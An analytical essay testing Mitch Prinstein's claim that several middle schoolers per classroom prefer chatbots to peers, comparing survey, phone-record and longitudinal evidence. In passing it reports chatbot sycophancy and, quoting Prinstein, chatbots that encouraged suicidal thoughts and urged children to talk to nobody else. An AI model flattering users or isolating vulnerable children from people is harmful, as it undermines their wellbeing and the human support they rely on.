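# Middle schoolers who prefer chatbots to peers: Mitch Prinstein's social-skills argument and its evidence

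## What Prinstein said and the survey behind it

Mitch Prinstein is a professor of psychology at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) and co-director of its Winston Center on Technology and Brain Development. In September 2026 he said that two to four children in each classroom prefer chatbots to their peers. He argued that young adolescents who replace peers with chatbots miss social learning that matters for life. The first claim is about how many children prefer chatbots and the second is about how children develop, and evidence for one doesn't do much to support the other.

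A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT or Character.AI, that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Scientific American's *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?* explains that chatbots string together humanlike replies by making predictions from patterns in existing data. Peers are children of about the same age and standing, whether or not they are friends, so the term includes a disliked classmate but not a parent, a teacher or an older cousin.

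Early adolescence runs from roughly age 10 to 14, which includes the US middle school years, grades 6 to 8. Most children go through much of puberty in this period, and many move from a school with one main teacher to one with several. Most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), so many middle schoolers are officially too young to have an account. Company records are therefore a poor guide to how these children use chatbots, and researchers mostly have to ask them.

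Companionship use means talking to a chatbot for company, friendship or emotional support rather than for schoolwork or information. Researchers define it in different ways. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for young people and funds research, defined it by product. According to Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025), its 2025 survey asked about AI companions, meaning "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", and excluded assistants and homework tools. But children also seek emotional support from homework tools. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas, told NPR that he studies with ChatGPT and Gemini, and that before a chemistry test he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. This counts as companionship use if the term is defined by purpose, but not under the survey's definition.

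Classifying use by purpose is also difficult. *Who our children talk to at night* (2026), a blog essay by Nonalgorithmic, cites a survey by the JED Foundation, a youth mental health organization, in which 57% of students said they used AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed, but only 12% used it for friendship or companionship. Both groups count as companionship users in the broad sense, though wanting to calm down before a test is different from wanting a friend.

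Preferring a chatbot means choosing it, or saying you would, when a peer is also available. Neither kind of use amounts to that. A child who talks to a chatbot at midnight because everyone else is asleep is using it for company without preferring it to anyone.

### The classroom figure

The exact wording of Prinstein's remark and the occasion on which he made it are unconfirmed. The wording matters more than usual because a researcher could measure "prefer" in several ways. Children could be asked whether they would rather spend time with a chatbot or someone their age, which they enjoy talking to more, or which they would go to with a problem. A twelve-year-old who would much rather ask a chatbot than her classmates about a rash might still much prefer their company at lunch, so whether she counts as one of the two to four depends on the question.

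It is also unclear whether "two to four per classroom" is a survey result or Prinstein's own paraphrase of one. It seems to be at least partly a paraphrase, since student surveys normally produce percentages, which someone then has to convert into children per class. In a class of 25, two to four children is 8% to 16%. A single survey figure could produce the whole range if the speaker had different class sizes in mind, since 12% is 2.4 children in a class of 20 and 3.6 in a class of 30. The range might instead reflect sampling error, or two questions with somewhat different answers.

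"Each classroom" is almost certainly too strong if taken literally. If 12% of students prefer chatbots and students are assigned to classes at random, a class of 25 would have three such children on average, but only about 65% of classes would have between two and four, and around 4% would have none. Friends also tend to share apps and habits, so the real spread is probably wider. This is a small complaint, because Prinstein was presumably describing an average. His description also leaves 21 to 23 of the 25 children who do not prefer chatbots, which fits with the Common Sense survey, where teens on the whole still preferred people, as Michigan Public reported.

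### The UNC study of middle schoolers

The best candidate for the source of the figure is a UNC study of middle schoolers in one state. On 30 October 2026 NPR described it as soon to be published and credited it to Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at UNC, and her colleagues there. The university, age group and timing all fit, but that evidence is circumstantial, and Prinstein may have been drawing on another UNC survey or on several sources. If he was using this study, he gave the figure before outsiders could check it against a published paper.

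It is clear which population the study covered and that it examined students who use chatbots for companionship. The rest is unconfirmed, including the state, the schools and grades, the sample size, the wording of the questions, any scales for loneliness, anxiety and depression, and the results. Some of these details could change how much weight the classroom figure deserves.

The number of schools matters, for example, because students at the same school share neighborhoods, phone rules and fashions, and so tend to resemble one another. This means 2,000 students from ten schools provide less information than 2,000 from all over a state. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of students per school and ρ measures how alike schoolmates are, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (complete agreement). With 200 students per school and a modest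 ρ of 0.02, the divisor is about 5, so the 2,000 students provide about as much information as 400 sampled independently. A result of 12% would then have a margin of error of roughly plus or minus three percentage points. In a class of 25, that is 2.2 to 3.8 children, which rounds to "two to four". These inputs are hypothetical, but they show that a fairly large study could leave a range as wide as Prinstein's.

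Using data from a single state is a separate problem, which a bigger sample from that state wouldn't fix. States differ in their rules on phones in school and in how much AI their schools provide, so a figure from one state is evidence about American classrooms in general only if that state is reasonably typical.

NPR's report was mainly about two other surveys, from Common Sense Media and the JED Foundation, and Maheux took part in neither, so their results are easy to mistake for the UNC study's. The finding Nonalgorithmic relays, that students who turned to AI for companionship reported more loneliness, anxiety and depression, comes from JED's survey. The UNC study may have found much the same, but crediting it with JED's result would count one survey twice.

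Maheux told NPR that preliminary data suggest children with worse mental health seek out AI for help, and that using it may then make things worse. Researchers call the first effect selection, meaning that children who are already lonely or distressed are more likely to turn to chatbots. Selection alone would produce a correlation even if chatbots did no harm.

### What Prinstein and his colleagues had said before

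Prinstein had been making a broader version of the argument for at least a year. In written testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 September 2025, Prinstein (2025) began by arguing that human development depends on social interaction. He wrote that parents teach by interacting with their children and that most schooling happens among teachers and peers. He traced "virtually every thought, attitude, behavior, and emotion" that adults display to childhood interactions with other people. He then warned that humans had begun to interact with AI "more substantially and frequently" than ever before.

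The testimony contrasts people with machines. The September 2026 remark contrasts only peers with machines, which is narrower and in one way harder to defend. A girl who asks a chatbot for advice instead of her mother has lost something according to the testimony, but nothing of the relevant kind according to the later remark, because her mother isn't a peer. A boy who has replaced his classmates with a chatbot but talks to his parents every evening has lost something only if peers teach him things that parents can't. The testimony's general point about social interaction doesn't establish that they do.

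Prinstein also wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of studies tie development to its social context, citing a 2016 chapter he wrote with Matteo Giletta on peer relations and developmental psychopathology, the study of how mental disorders arise as children grow up. This is the subject he knows best, and there is no reason to doubt that the literature is that large. But the chapter came out six years before ChatGPT, and research from that time can show that peers matter without showing how an hour with a modern chatbot affects a child, or how the child would otherwise have spent that hour.

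He also wrote an American Psychological Association report on AI and adolescent well-being. Brain & Life's *How AI Impacts Youth Mental Health*, which covers chatbots encouraging suicidal thoughts, mentions the report and quotes Prinstein on what he saw in these cases. He said the children had come to believe that the chatbot knew more than humans do, and that it would sometimes encourage them to talk to nobody else. This is a direct way for chatbot use to make children lose touch with people, but Prinstein observed it in tragedies. To apply to three children in an ordinary classroom, his argument would need a more ordinary explanation, such as the chatbot being easier to talk to.

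The article also raises the concern that chatbots could replace relationships with peers. So the main points of the September remark were already public, and the number was the new element.

Eva Telzer, who works with Prinstein at UNC, found children as young as 8 using generative AI, meaning software that produces new text or images, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Teens say they are turning to AI for friendship*. She also found teenagers using it for companionship and to explore their sexuality. One of the most popular apps in her focus groups was SpicyChat AI, a free role-playing app intended for adults. Teenagers want some things from a chatbot that they would never have asked of a classmate, so preferring a chatbot for those things doesn't necessarily mean they have turned away from anyone.

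The UNC group's worries extend well beyond peers. In the same Associated Press story, republished by WCCB Charlotte, Telzer worried that young people no longer trust themselves to make a decision and want feedback from AI before they feel an idea is acceptable. In Children and Screens' *AI Social Companions and Youth*, Maheux is concerned that children may come to feel purposeless when a tool can finish their homework faster and better than they can, or advise them on friendship. Nonalgorithmic paraphrases her as adding that chatbots may soothe children for now but get in the way of their learning to cope with everyday stress. That last concern is close to Prinstein's, since both are about practice that a child doesn't get. Unlike coping with stress, though, dealing with other people isn't something a person can learn partly alone.

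### The argument in five premises

Laid out step by step, the argument from the classroom figure to lasting harm looks like this:

1. A noticeable share of middle schoolers prefer chatbots to peers. Prinstein stated this.
2. The preference reduces their contact with peers. Prinstein spoke of children who replace peers with chatbots, which assumes the reduction without asserting how often it happens.
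3. Contact with peers is where children of this age learn social skills. Prinstein stated this, and his Senate testimony contains a broader form of it.
4. Chatbots do not teach those skills. The argument needs this and leaves it unsaid.
5. What children miss now is hard to make up later. Prinstein stated half of this, in saying that the learning matters for life.

Preferring chatbots to peers is different from replacing peers with them, and the difference is easy to miss. The claim that children who replace their peers with chatbots lose out could be true even if hardly any child had done so. Listeners who hear it alongside a count of children who prefer chatbots will naturally assume the two groups are the same, but they may not be. Preference leads to replacement only through displacement, where time with a chatbot reduces the time or depth of contact with people. Middle schoolers are a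 slightly odd group in which to look for displacement, because they have to spend most of the day at school with hundreds of peers whatever they would prefer. It would have to appear at lunch, after school, or in how much they tell each other.

Social skills are learned abilities for dealing with people, such as reading feelings, taking turns, disagreeing, repairing a quarrel and coping with rejection. The argument would hold even if chatbots taught these skills, provided they taught them much less well than peers do. One reason to expect this is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, which gives a child little practice in disagreeing. But many teens say they use chatbots to find the right tone for messages in sensitive situations, according to an Associated Press story that WCCB Charlotte republished. That could help them learn to deal with peers or keep them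 from learning to find the right tone themselves.

A skill can matter for life without being hard to make up later, as with swimming, which people can learn at thirty. For the loss to last, early adolescence has to be something like a sensitive period, a stage of development in which a given experience has a larger or longer-lasting effect than at other ages. Michael Robb of Common Sense Media comes closer to claiming this than Prinstein did. In Children and Screens, he calls adolescence a critical window in which young people build the structure of their adult social and emotional life. But a child who spends seventh grade with a chatbot still has all of high school left in that window, so Robb's claim supports the argument only if the earlier years matter more than the later ones, or if a child who falls behind at twelve finds it harder to catch up at fifteen.

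The argument depends on some premises more than others. If the classroom figure is too high, the argument applies to fewer children but is just as sound for them. If preferring chatbots doesn't reduce children's contact with peers, they don't miss any learning, however many of them prefer chatbots. And if children can catch up later, the remaining harm is a bad year or two, which would still matter to a lonely twelve-year-old but isn't the harm Prinstein described.

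So the number of children harmed could be much smaller than the number who prefer chatbots. Suppose that three children in a class of 25 prefer chatbots, that half of such children see less of their peers as a result, and that half of those never make up what they missed. That would be fewer than one child per class, but more than twenty in a middle school of 750.

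## How many children prefer chatbots to peers

Most published figures on children and chatbots measure something other than preference. Headlines tend to merge five things:

- ever having used a chatbot
- companionship use
- finding a chatbot as satisfying to talk to as people
- preferring a chatbot for some topics
- preferring a chatbot overall

Prinstein's remark sounds like a claim about overall preference, which is also the hardest of these to measure.

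A thirteen-year-old boy who eats lunch with the same four friends every day might ask ChatGPT whether something about his body is normal. He has then used a chatbot, and because he was worried when he asked, a broad definition would also count him as a companionship user. He would probably say that the chatbot was easier to ask than a friend, and he does prefer it for this topic, but someone who watched him at lunch would not say that he prefers chatbots to peers in general.

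A girl who talks to a chatbot for only ten minutes a week, when her parents let her, might still prefer it to her classmates. She would barely show up in data on use, though she is the kind of child Prinstein described. A count of users can therefore miss children who prefer chatbots, as well as include children who don't. There are probably many more children like the boy, who uses chatbots but doesn't prefer them, so the number of users would greatly overestimate the number who prefer chatbots.

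### From a percentage to a classroom

If 12% of students prefer chatbots overall and schools assign them to classes at random, the chance that a class of 25 contains exactly k of them is

C(25, k) × 0.12^k × 0.88^(25 − k)

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to pick k children out of 25. This formula gives the 65% of classes with two to four such children. It also gives 14% of classes with just one and 17% with five or more.

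Real classes would vary more than this because friends share apps and because schools group students by grade, often by math attainment, and sometimes by language or special educational needs. Chatbot use rises with age, so an eighth-grade class should differ from a sixth-grade class in the same school.

Statisticians can allow for this by letting the underlying rate vary between classes around an average of 12%. The amount of variation depends on ρ, which here applies to classmates instead of schoolmates. If ρ is 0.05, which is only a guess, the average stays at three per class, but the share of classes with two to four falls from 65% to about 45%. The share with none rises from 4% to 13%, and the share with five or more from 17% to 23%.

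Giving a figure per classroom also encourages teachers to check it against their own students, which doesn't work. About 23% of randomly assigned classes would have exactly two children who prefer chatbots, whether the true rate were 12% or 5%. So a teacher who can name two such students has learned essentially nothing about which rate is right.

### The 2025 survey and its two headlines

Many of the numbers still cited come from one survey of AI companions, which is old for this subject. According to KTVU's *Bay Area study finds 31% of teens find AI chats 'as satisfying'*, Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 teens aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. Common Sense Media's press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, leads with the 72% who had used a companion at least once. Robb, in *AI Companions Presentation*, reports that 33% used one for social interaction and relationships,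 a category that includes emotional support and friendship as well as role-playing and conversation practice. So fewer than half of the teens who had tried a companion used one for anything social.

In the survey's most quoted result, about one in three teens found conversations with companions at least as satisfying as those with real-life friends, according to the release. KTVU reports that 21% found them about as satisfying and 10% found them more satisfying. Education Week (2025) reported that about one in three teens who use companions found their time with them "more satisfying" than time with friends, which is roughly three times the actual share. Michigan Public gave a very different impression of the same survey, with a headline saying that teens still prefer human interaction, which is a fair description of the majority.

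It is also unclear whether the 10% describes "teens", as in the release, or only teens who use companions, as in Education Week. The second reading makes more sense, since a teen who has never talked to a companion has nothing to compare with her friends. In that case, the 10% is about 7% of all teens, or just under two children in a class of 25 instead of two or three.

The 7% figure measures how satisfying teens find conversation, not their overall preference. A teen can find a chatbot more satisfying to talk to than her friends and still want her friends for basketball, gossip and the bus ride home. But the question compared chatbots with friends, the peers a child likes best, while Prinstein spoke of peers. The share who would choose a chatbot over an ordinary classmate could well be higher, which would support his argument.

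Education Week also reported that about a third of companion users had chosen to talk to AI instead of a real person about something important or serious. This is a better measure of preference than satisfaction is, because it counts choices teens say they made. But a single choice was enough to count, so the figure would include both the boy who asked about his body and a teen who no longer confides in anyone.

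### A forced choice, topic by topic

The best published evidence on preference comes from a newer survey, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). The polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 online between 18 and 26 March 2026. The survey asked whom they would "ask or chat with first" about four topics, if given the choice: a trusted adult, a friend, an AI chatbot, someone else or no one.

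| Topic | Trusted adult | Friend | AI chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings or personal problems | 56% | 32% | 5% |
| Health or body | 73% | 8% | 12% |
| Schoolwork or homework | 58% | 15% | 23% |
| Decisions about the future | 75% | 14% | 5% |

For feelings, only 5% would go to a chatbot first, which is just over one child in a class of 25 and well below Prinstein's range. The sampling error on this figure is about 1.6 percentage points either way, after allowing for the survey's weighting, so it can't account for the gap.

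But this comparison doesn't quite fit Prinstein's claim, because most children chose an adult, and we don't know whether they would go to a friend or a chatbot second. Among the children who picked a friend or a chatbot, the chatbot's share for feelings is 5 out of 37, or about 14%, which is within Prinstein's 8% to 16%. That figure would apply to the whole class if the children who chose adults would split the same way, but there isn't much reason to assume they would. Children who are close to their parents may also be better at making friends, or they may need friends less.

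On two of the four topics, health and schoolwork, more children chose a chatbot than a friend as the first place to go. This is more striking than the 5%, but it is weak evidence about whether children are turning away from each other. Few twelve-year-olds can give good medical advice, and children who ask a chatbot about a rash would mostly have asked a parent, searched online or worried in silence instead. Personal problems are a better test, since talking them over is a large part of what friends do together.

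Older children were more likely to ask a chatbot first about health and schoolwork. For health, the shares were 9% of those aged 9 to 12, 11% of those aged 13 to 15, and 19% of those aged 16 and 17. For schoolwork, they were 14%, 25% and 38%. Middle schoolers fall across the two younger groups, so about 10% is a reasonable figure for them on health. Figures for teenagers in general will therefore tend to overstate the share of middle schoolers who prefer chatbots, at least on these two topics.

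The preference was also more common among unhappy and lonely children. Of those who often felt lonely, 14% would take their feelings to a chatbot first, compared with 3% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. The share was 16% among children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, and 2% among those who rated it at 9 or 10. Whether loneliness and unhappiness lead children to prefer chatbots or result from using them, the two or three children in a class of 25 who have this preference are unlikely to be a random sample of the class, and a school with more unhappy students should have more of them.

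In the same survey, 37% of children who used AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. That is about 32% of all the children surveyed, roughly six times the 5% who would choose a chatbot first for this. Among AI users, 11% agreed that AI sometimes seems to understand them better than most people do, compared with 22% of those who found it very or pretty hard to make friends. Feeling understood might lead a child to prefer a chatbot, but a child can feel this way and still prefer to talk to people.

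The survey reached children through parents who had already joined SSRS's panel, and the response rate was about 4% after counting people who declined at any stage. Weighting corrects for characteristics such as age, race and parents' education, but not for whatever makes a family willing to answer surveys. Children who know that a parent passed on the link may also hesitate to say that they would rather confide in a chatbot. That would make the 5% too low, though it's hard to say by how much.

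### Surveys that measured use

Other large surveys mainly show what children do with chatbots. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 US teens aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center between 25 September and 9 October 2025. They found that 64% used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation, and 12% had used them for emotional support or advice. The last two figures include every teen who had ever done so, whether once or every night. The sample also leaves out most middle schoolers, since sixth and seventh graders are mostly younger than 13.

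The Jed Foundation (2026) surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026 and released preliminary findings in July. More than one in ten talked to AI for companionship, nearly a third used it for advice on relationships or solving problems, and nearly three in five had used it when sad, stressed or lonely. The 12% and 57% in the Nonalgorithmic essay match the first and last of these figures, so they look like more exact versions of the same results.

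The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) describes a national study, run by the research company Surgo Health, in which 12% of young people who reported mental health struggles used generative AI for mental health support. This figure is easy to confuse with the 12% for companionship, but it matches only by coincidence, since the companionship figure is a share of students in general.

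The figures in JED's July results don't establish its introductory claim that some students use AI in ways that "replace human interaction or support". They count students who asked AI, so a student who asked both AI and two friends for advice about a quarrel is counted the same as one who asked only AI.

The Jed Foundation also found that middle schoolers were more likely than high schoolers to use AI when sad, stressed or lonely. This seems to conflict with the Common Sense Media survey, in which discussing feelings with AI rose with age, from 29% of AI users aged 9 to 12 to 48% of those aged 16 and 17. But both could be true, because a sad eleven-year-old might use AI to make funny pictures of her cat without discussing her feelings with it. Younger children may use AI more for distraction and older ones more for talking, which would make the middle school result weaker evidence about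 companionship than it seems.

JED found the same loneliness and poorer mental health among students who used AI for emotional support, for advice or in difficult moments as among those who used it for companionship. All of these groups were also more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts and behaviors. This is probably partly because students who were already struggling turned to chatbots, since some of that history must have come before they used one. The students came from 21 schools and districts enrolled in JED's own mental health and suicide prevention programs. Schools may join such programs because their students are struggling, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere, even with so large a sample.

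### The survey that asked about preference outright

At least one research group has asked teens directly whether they prefer chatbots to people. For *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026) at Boston Children's Hospital's Digital Wellness Lab surveyed 1,010 US teens aged 13 to 17 in November and December 2025, along with teens in Brazil and France. In the questionnaire, which the lab published separately (Digital Wellness Lab, 2026), teens who have chatted with an AI companion rate how far they agree that "I prefer to talk to an AI companion than a real person" and say which of the two is easier to talk to. The lab's report gives no results for either question.

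The answers would be the closest thing available to a test of Prinstein's number, but they wouldn't settle it, since "a real person" could be a parent or a teacher. Another item in the questionnaire might be a better test. It asks teens how likely they would be to seek help with a personal problem from each of several sources, including a friend or peer and an AI chatbot, on the same seven-point scale. Counting the teens who rated the chatbot above the friend would directly compare chatbots with peers.

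Bickham and colleagues found that 65% of US teens who used chatbots daily agreed that interacting with their chatbot was easier or more comfortable than interacting with a real person, compared with 36% of less frequent users. Weighting the two groups by size gives close to half of recent users. The wording matters, though, because ease is a poor measure of preference. Most people find it easier to watch television than to go to a party, but many still go and are glad they did.

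The sample also calls for caution because every participant had already used a chatbot, and all came from a commercial network of people who take surveys for compensation. About 10% were homeschooled and 4% attended private boarding schools, both well above what one would expect among American teens. Google sponsored the study, and Bickham disclosed that he had consulted for the company. Among daily users, 46% agreed that they thought of their chatbot as a real person. Some may have meant it, but the figure is so high that others were probably agreeing with whatever statement came up, despite the attention checks.

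Converting the results into children per class shows why Prinstein's figure can seem better supported than it is.

| What the researchers counted | Survey and ages | Result | Children in a class of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has used an AI chatbot | Common Sense Media, 2026, ages 9–17 | 67% | 17 |
| Finds companions as satisfying as friends, or more | Common Sense Media, 2025, ages 13–17 | 31% | 8 |
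| Finds companions more satisfying than friends | Same survey, reported by KTVU | 10% | 2 or 3 |
| Has used chatbots for emotional support or advice | McClain and colleagues, ages 13–17 | 12% | 3 |
| Talks to AI for companionship | The Jed Foundation, middle and high school | More than 10% | About 3 |
| Would ask a chatbot first about health | Common Sense Media, 2026, ages 9–17 | 12% | 3 |
| Would talk to a chatbot first about feelings | Common Sense Media, 2026, ages 9–17 | 5% | 1 |
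| Prefers talking to a companion over a real person | Digital Wellness Lab, ages 13–17 | No published result | Unknown |

Several of these figures come out at about three children per class, but they measure different things and may count different children. Their similarity can make "two to four" seem better established than it is. For example, finding that three children in a class have asked a chatbot for emotional support doesn't corroborate a claim that three prefer chatbots to peers.

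The Common Sense Media figures make Prinstein's two to four children per class plausible if he meant children who would rather take a personal problem to a chatbot than to a friend. If he meant children who prefer chatbots to peers overall, the number seems likely to be lower, perhaps one per class or fewer, because most children who like a chatbot for some things presumably still want people for others. The UNC survey could show otherwise, depending on how its question was worded.

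### What phone records show

All these surveys rely on children's own accounts, and people are bad at estimating their phone use. Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, avoided this problem by recording use directly. They analyzed data from 6,488 children aged 4 to 17 whose parents had installed Aura, a commercial monitoring app, between September 2024 and April 2025. Aura records when a child is typing into a given app. For ChatGPT, the researchers also used internet traffic data.

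About 32% of the children had used a generative AI app, including 20.5% of those aged 10 to 12 and 42% of those aged 13 and 14. Among children who had used one, median use was 0.18 minutes a day, or about 11 seconds. The mean was 2.37 minutes because a few children used the apps heavily, including one who averaged nearly three hours a day.

These data allow a rough check of the classroom figure. Across the two age groups, about 31% of children aged 10 to 14 had used one of the apps, and three-quarters of those users averaged less than 50 seconds a day. That leaves about 8% of all children this age, or two in a class of 25, who used the apps for longer, though that could still mean only a minute a day.

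Heavy users were even rarer. Maheux and colleagues describe a small group who used the apps for over 40 minutes a day. That threshold comes from adding three standard deviations to the mean for weekend days, not from counting the children above it, but the average limits how many there could be. Users aged 10 to 14 averaged about three minutes on weekend days. If more than 7.5% of them had averaged 40 minutes or more, those children alone would have pushed the group's average above three minutes. So at most about 2% of all children this age used the apps that much at weekends, or roughly one child for every two classes.

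Children have more freedom to choose their company on weekends. Users aged 10 to 12 averaged 3.1 minutes on weekend days and 2.25 on weekdays, while the median barely changed, so the extra time came from a few heavy users. They may have been choosing chatbots over peers when school no longer brought them together, or they may only have had more free time for everything.

The researchers also found that children spent about 1.5 minutes on generative AI for every 100 minutes on social apps. Children who spent more time on one tended to spend more on the other, although the correlation was weak, at 0.20. The heavier chatbot users were therefore not, as a group, avoiding the apps where their classmates are. But time on social apps isn't always time with peers, since a child can spend an hour watching strangers' videos without talking to anyone she knows.

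These records show far less companion use than the 2025 companion survey, in which 72% of teens reported having used AI companions. Maheux and colleagues list seven apps marketed for companionship that had at least ten users each, including PolyBuzz and Character.AI. Together the apps had 423 users, with anyone who used two of them counted twice. Even if all 423 were different children and all were 13 or older, they would make up only 12.5% of the teens in the sample. The survey began just as the phone data ended, so growth in use can't explain much of the gap. Some teens in the survey probably counted ChatGPT, or the chatbot inside Snapchat, as a companion. That is reasonable if they talk to it like one, but it means the 72% can't be read as the share of teens with an account on something like Character.AI.

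The phone records, however, leave out voice conversations and chatbots opened in a web browser. They cover only apps whose main purpose is generative AI, so a chatbot built into a social app doesn't count. They probably miss school laptops too, and in the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 47% of AI users aged 9 to 12 used AI on a school device. Keystrokes also understate the time children spend with chatbots, since a child may type one line and then read six paragraphs.

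The families were also unusual because they had paid for an app that monitors children and can restrict what they use. For these reasons, Maheux and colleagues think their estimates are conservative. The data also stop in April 2025, and both chatbots and children's habits have changed since then. Even if the true median were ten times as high, it would be under two minutes a day, but the number of heavy users could have grown a lot without changing the median much.

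More fundamentally, the records don't show why a child opened the app. A girl who prefers a chatbot to her classmates but gets only ten minutes a week with it would look like a lighter user than a boy who spends an hour a day making up stories with Character.AI and reads them to his friends.

### What children choose when they have the choice

Phone records also don't show what else a child could have been doing. Survey questions make the alternatives clear, but the child's answer has no consequences. An experiment can avoid both problems by giving a child a real choice between a chatbot and a person and recording which one she picks.

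Researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden took this approach in a September 2026 study, in which children aged six and eight chose between a parent and ChatGPT. This measures preference more directly than a questionnaire does, but the children were younger than middle schoolers and the alternative to ChatGPT was a parent, not a peer. A parent usually knows more than a classmate, so children should be less likely to choose ChatGPT over a parent for factual questions. The reverse might be true for embarrassing questions, at least for a thirteen-year-old, who may be especially reluctant to ask a parent. The choices of six-year-olds in this study are therefore weak evidence of whether they would prefer a chatbot to a classmate at twelve.

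A version that tested Prinstein's claim would give children aged 11 to 13 a choice between a chatbot and a classmate. The choice of classmate would matter, because children could easily prefer a close friend to the chatbot but prefer the chatbot to someone picked from the class list. The researchers would also need to vary the situation. A homework question would mostly test which of the two was more useful, while a free half hour would come much closer to testing overall preference. They would also need to repeat the test over several weeks, since children may choose the chatbot on the first day because it is new.

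## Whether chatbots replace time with peers

The second premise of Prinstein's argument requires that chatbots reduce children's contact with peers. When a twelve-year-old talks to a chatbot for an hour after dinner, she loses that contact if she would otherwise have been texting a friend, but not if she would have been watching videos alone.

Most surveys measure chatbot use and loneliness, but not what children gave up to use chatbots. The two tend to go together, as the Jed Foundation found among its students. Displacement could explain this correlation, but selection would also produce it, and so could compensation or addition. Compensation means that a chatbot fills an existing gap, as when a boy with nobody to talk to in the evenings talks to a chatbot. Addition means that chatbot time replaces television, games or other things a child does alone, and leaves contact with people unchanged.

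Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 students in a middle school use chatbots for companionship. A survey finds that 40% of these students are lonely, compared with 20% of the other 900. The chatbot users spend five hours a week with friends outside school, while everyone else spends seven. The correlation between using chatbots for companionship and being lonely is 0.14. Each row of this table gives a different history that would lead to these survey results.

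| | Users lonely before chatbots | Users lonely now | Hours with friends before | Hours with friends now | What chatbot time replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 7 | 5 | Time with friends |
| Selection | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 5 | 5 | Anything except friends |
| Compensation | 55 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 5 | 5 | Time with nobody to talk to |
| Addition | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 5 | 5 | Television and games |

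In the displacement row, the users were no lonelier than their schoolmates until chatbots replaced two hours a week that they had spent with friends. This change made 20 more of them lonely. In the compensation row, chatbots have relieved the loneliness of 15 children. A researcher who visited the two schools today would get the same answers at both.

Selection and addition have the same numbers in the table because both can be true of the same child. Selection is about which children turn to chatbots, and addition is about what they stop doing. Addition wouldn't create a correlation by itself, so the table assumes that the children who took up chatbots already spent less time with friends. A mixture of explanations is probably more realistic. If 30 of the 100 users had been lonely beforehand and another 10 became lonely afterward, selection and displacement would each explain half of the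 20-point gap.

Loneliness doesn't have to rise when time with friends falls, although the displacement row shows the two changing together. Loneliness is a feeling, while the second premise is about contact. A boy who feels less lonely after talking to a chatbot may stop asking to join the others at the basketball court. The chatbot would then have reduced his contact with peers by easing his loneliness. So a study in which chatbots reduce loneliness isn't necessarily good news for children's social practice, and a study in which they increase it doesn't show that anyone spent less time with friends.

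Counting hours with peers can also miss a loss of depth in those friendships. A girl might eat lunch with the same friends every day but tell only a chatbot that her parents are separating. Her time with peers hasn't changed, but she has missed a conversation that could have mattered to her and her friends.

### Adults followed for a year

One way to separate these explanations is to survey the same people several times and see what changes first. Folk and Dunn did this with adults over 12 months in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia completed at least one of the four surveys, and 979 completed all four. The participants' average age was 40. In any given survey, 26% to 30%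 had used chatbots socially in the previous four months. Social use could include asking for advice on a life decision as well as seeking company.

People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, as you would expect if isolated people turn to chatbots. But people who used chatbots more also tended to feel more isolated four months later, which that tendency alone doesn't explain.

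This second result depends on a single question about emotional isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that the broader measure captures a more stable self-image, which a few months of chatbot use wouldn't be expected to change. Chance could also explain the difference, because a single question is a noisy measure and the analyses were exploratory, which is why Folk and Dunn urge caution. The two results may also differ less than they seem, since an effect that just reaches statistical significance can be almost the same size as one that just misses it.

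Even if chatbot use reliably came before isolation, that wouldn't prove it caused the isolation. Folk and Dunn accounted for major events such as moving and breaking up with a partner, but many social losses are more gradual. For example, a seventh grader whose best friend is drifting toward another group might start talking to a chatbot in October, when she first notices, and feel most isolated in February, when the friendship is over. Her chatbot use would have come first, but losing her friend would have caused the isolation.

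Folk and Dunn also measured how people felt about their contact with others, not how much contact they had. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, came closer to testing whether chatbots replace time with other people. They surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, then followed up with 439 of them about a year later and asked how much time they spent with other people in person.

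People who used chatbots more heavily at the second survey spent less time with others. The standardized coefficient was −0.17, so someone whose use was one standard deviation above average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. By itself, a link of this size would account for only about 3% of the variation in time spent with people. Those who spent less time with others also had somewhat lower well-being, with a coefficient of about 0.14. Multiplying the two coefficients gives roughly 0.02 standard deviations of well-being, which is the most that lost contact could explain in this model. Because this is an average, a few people could still have lost a great deal.

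The bigger problem is that Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so they couldn't tell whether it had fallen. A man who had spent most evenings alone for ten years before he tried Character.AI would fit the pattern as well as one who had stopped seeing his friends because of it. The researchers assumed in their statistical model that chatbot use affects in-person time, but these data can't rule out the reverse. They fairly describe their results as consistent with displacement, but they are also consistent with selection.

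Only 37% of the original participants returned, mostly because many had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Lighter users and people with lower well-being at the start were more likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they could measure between those who returned and those who didn't.

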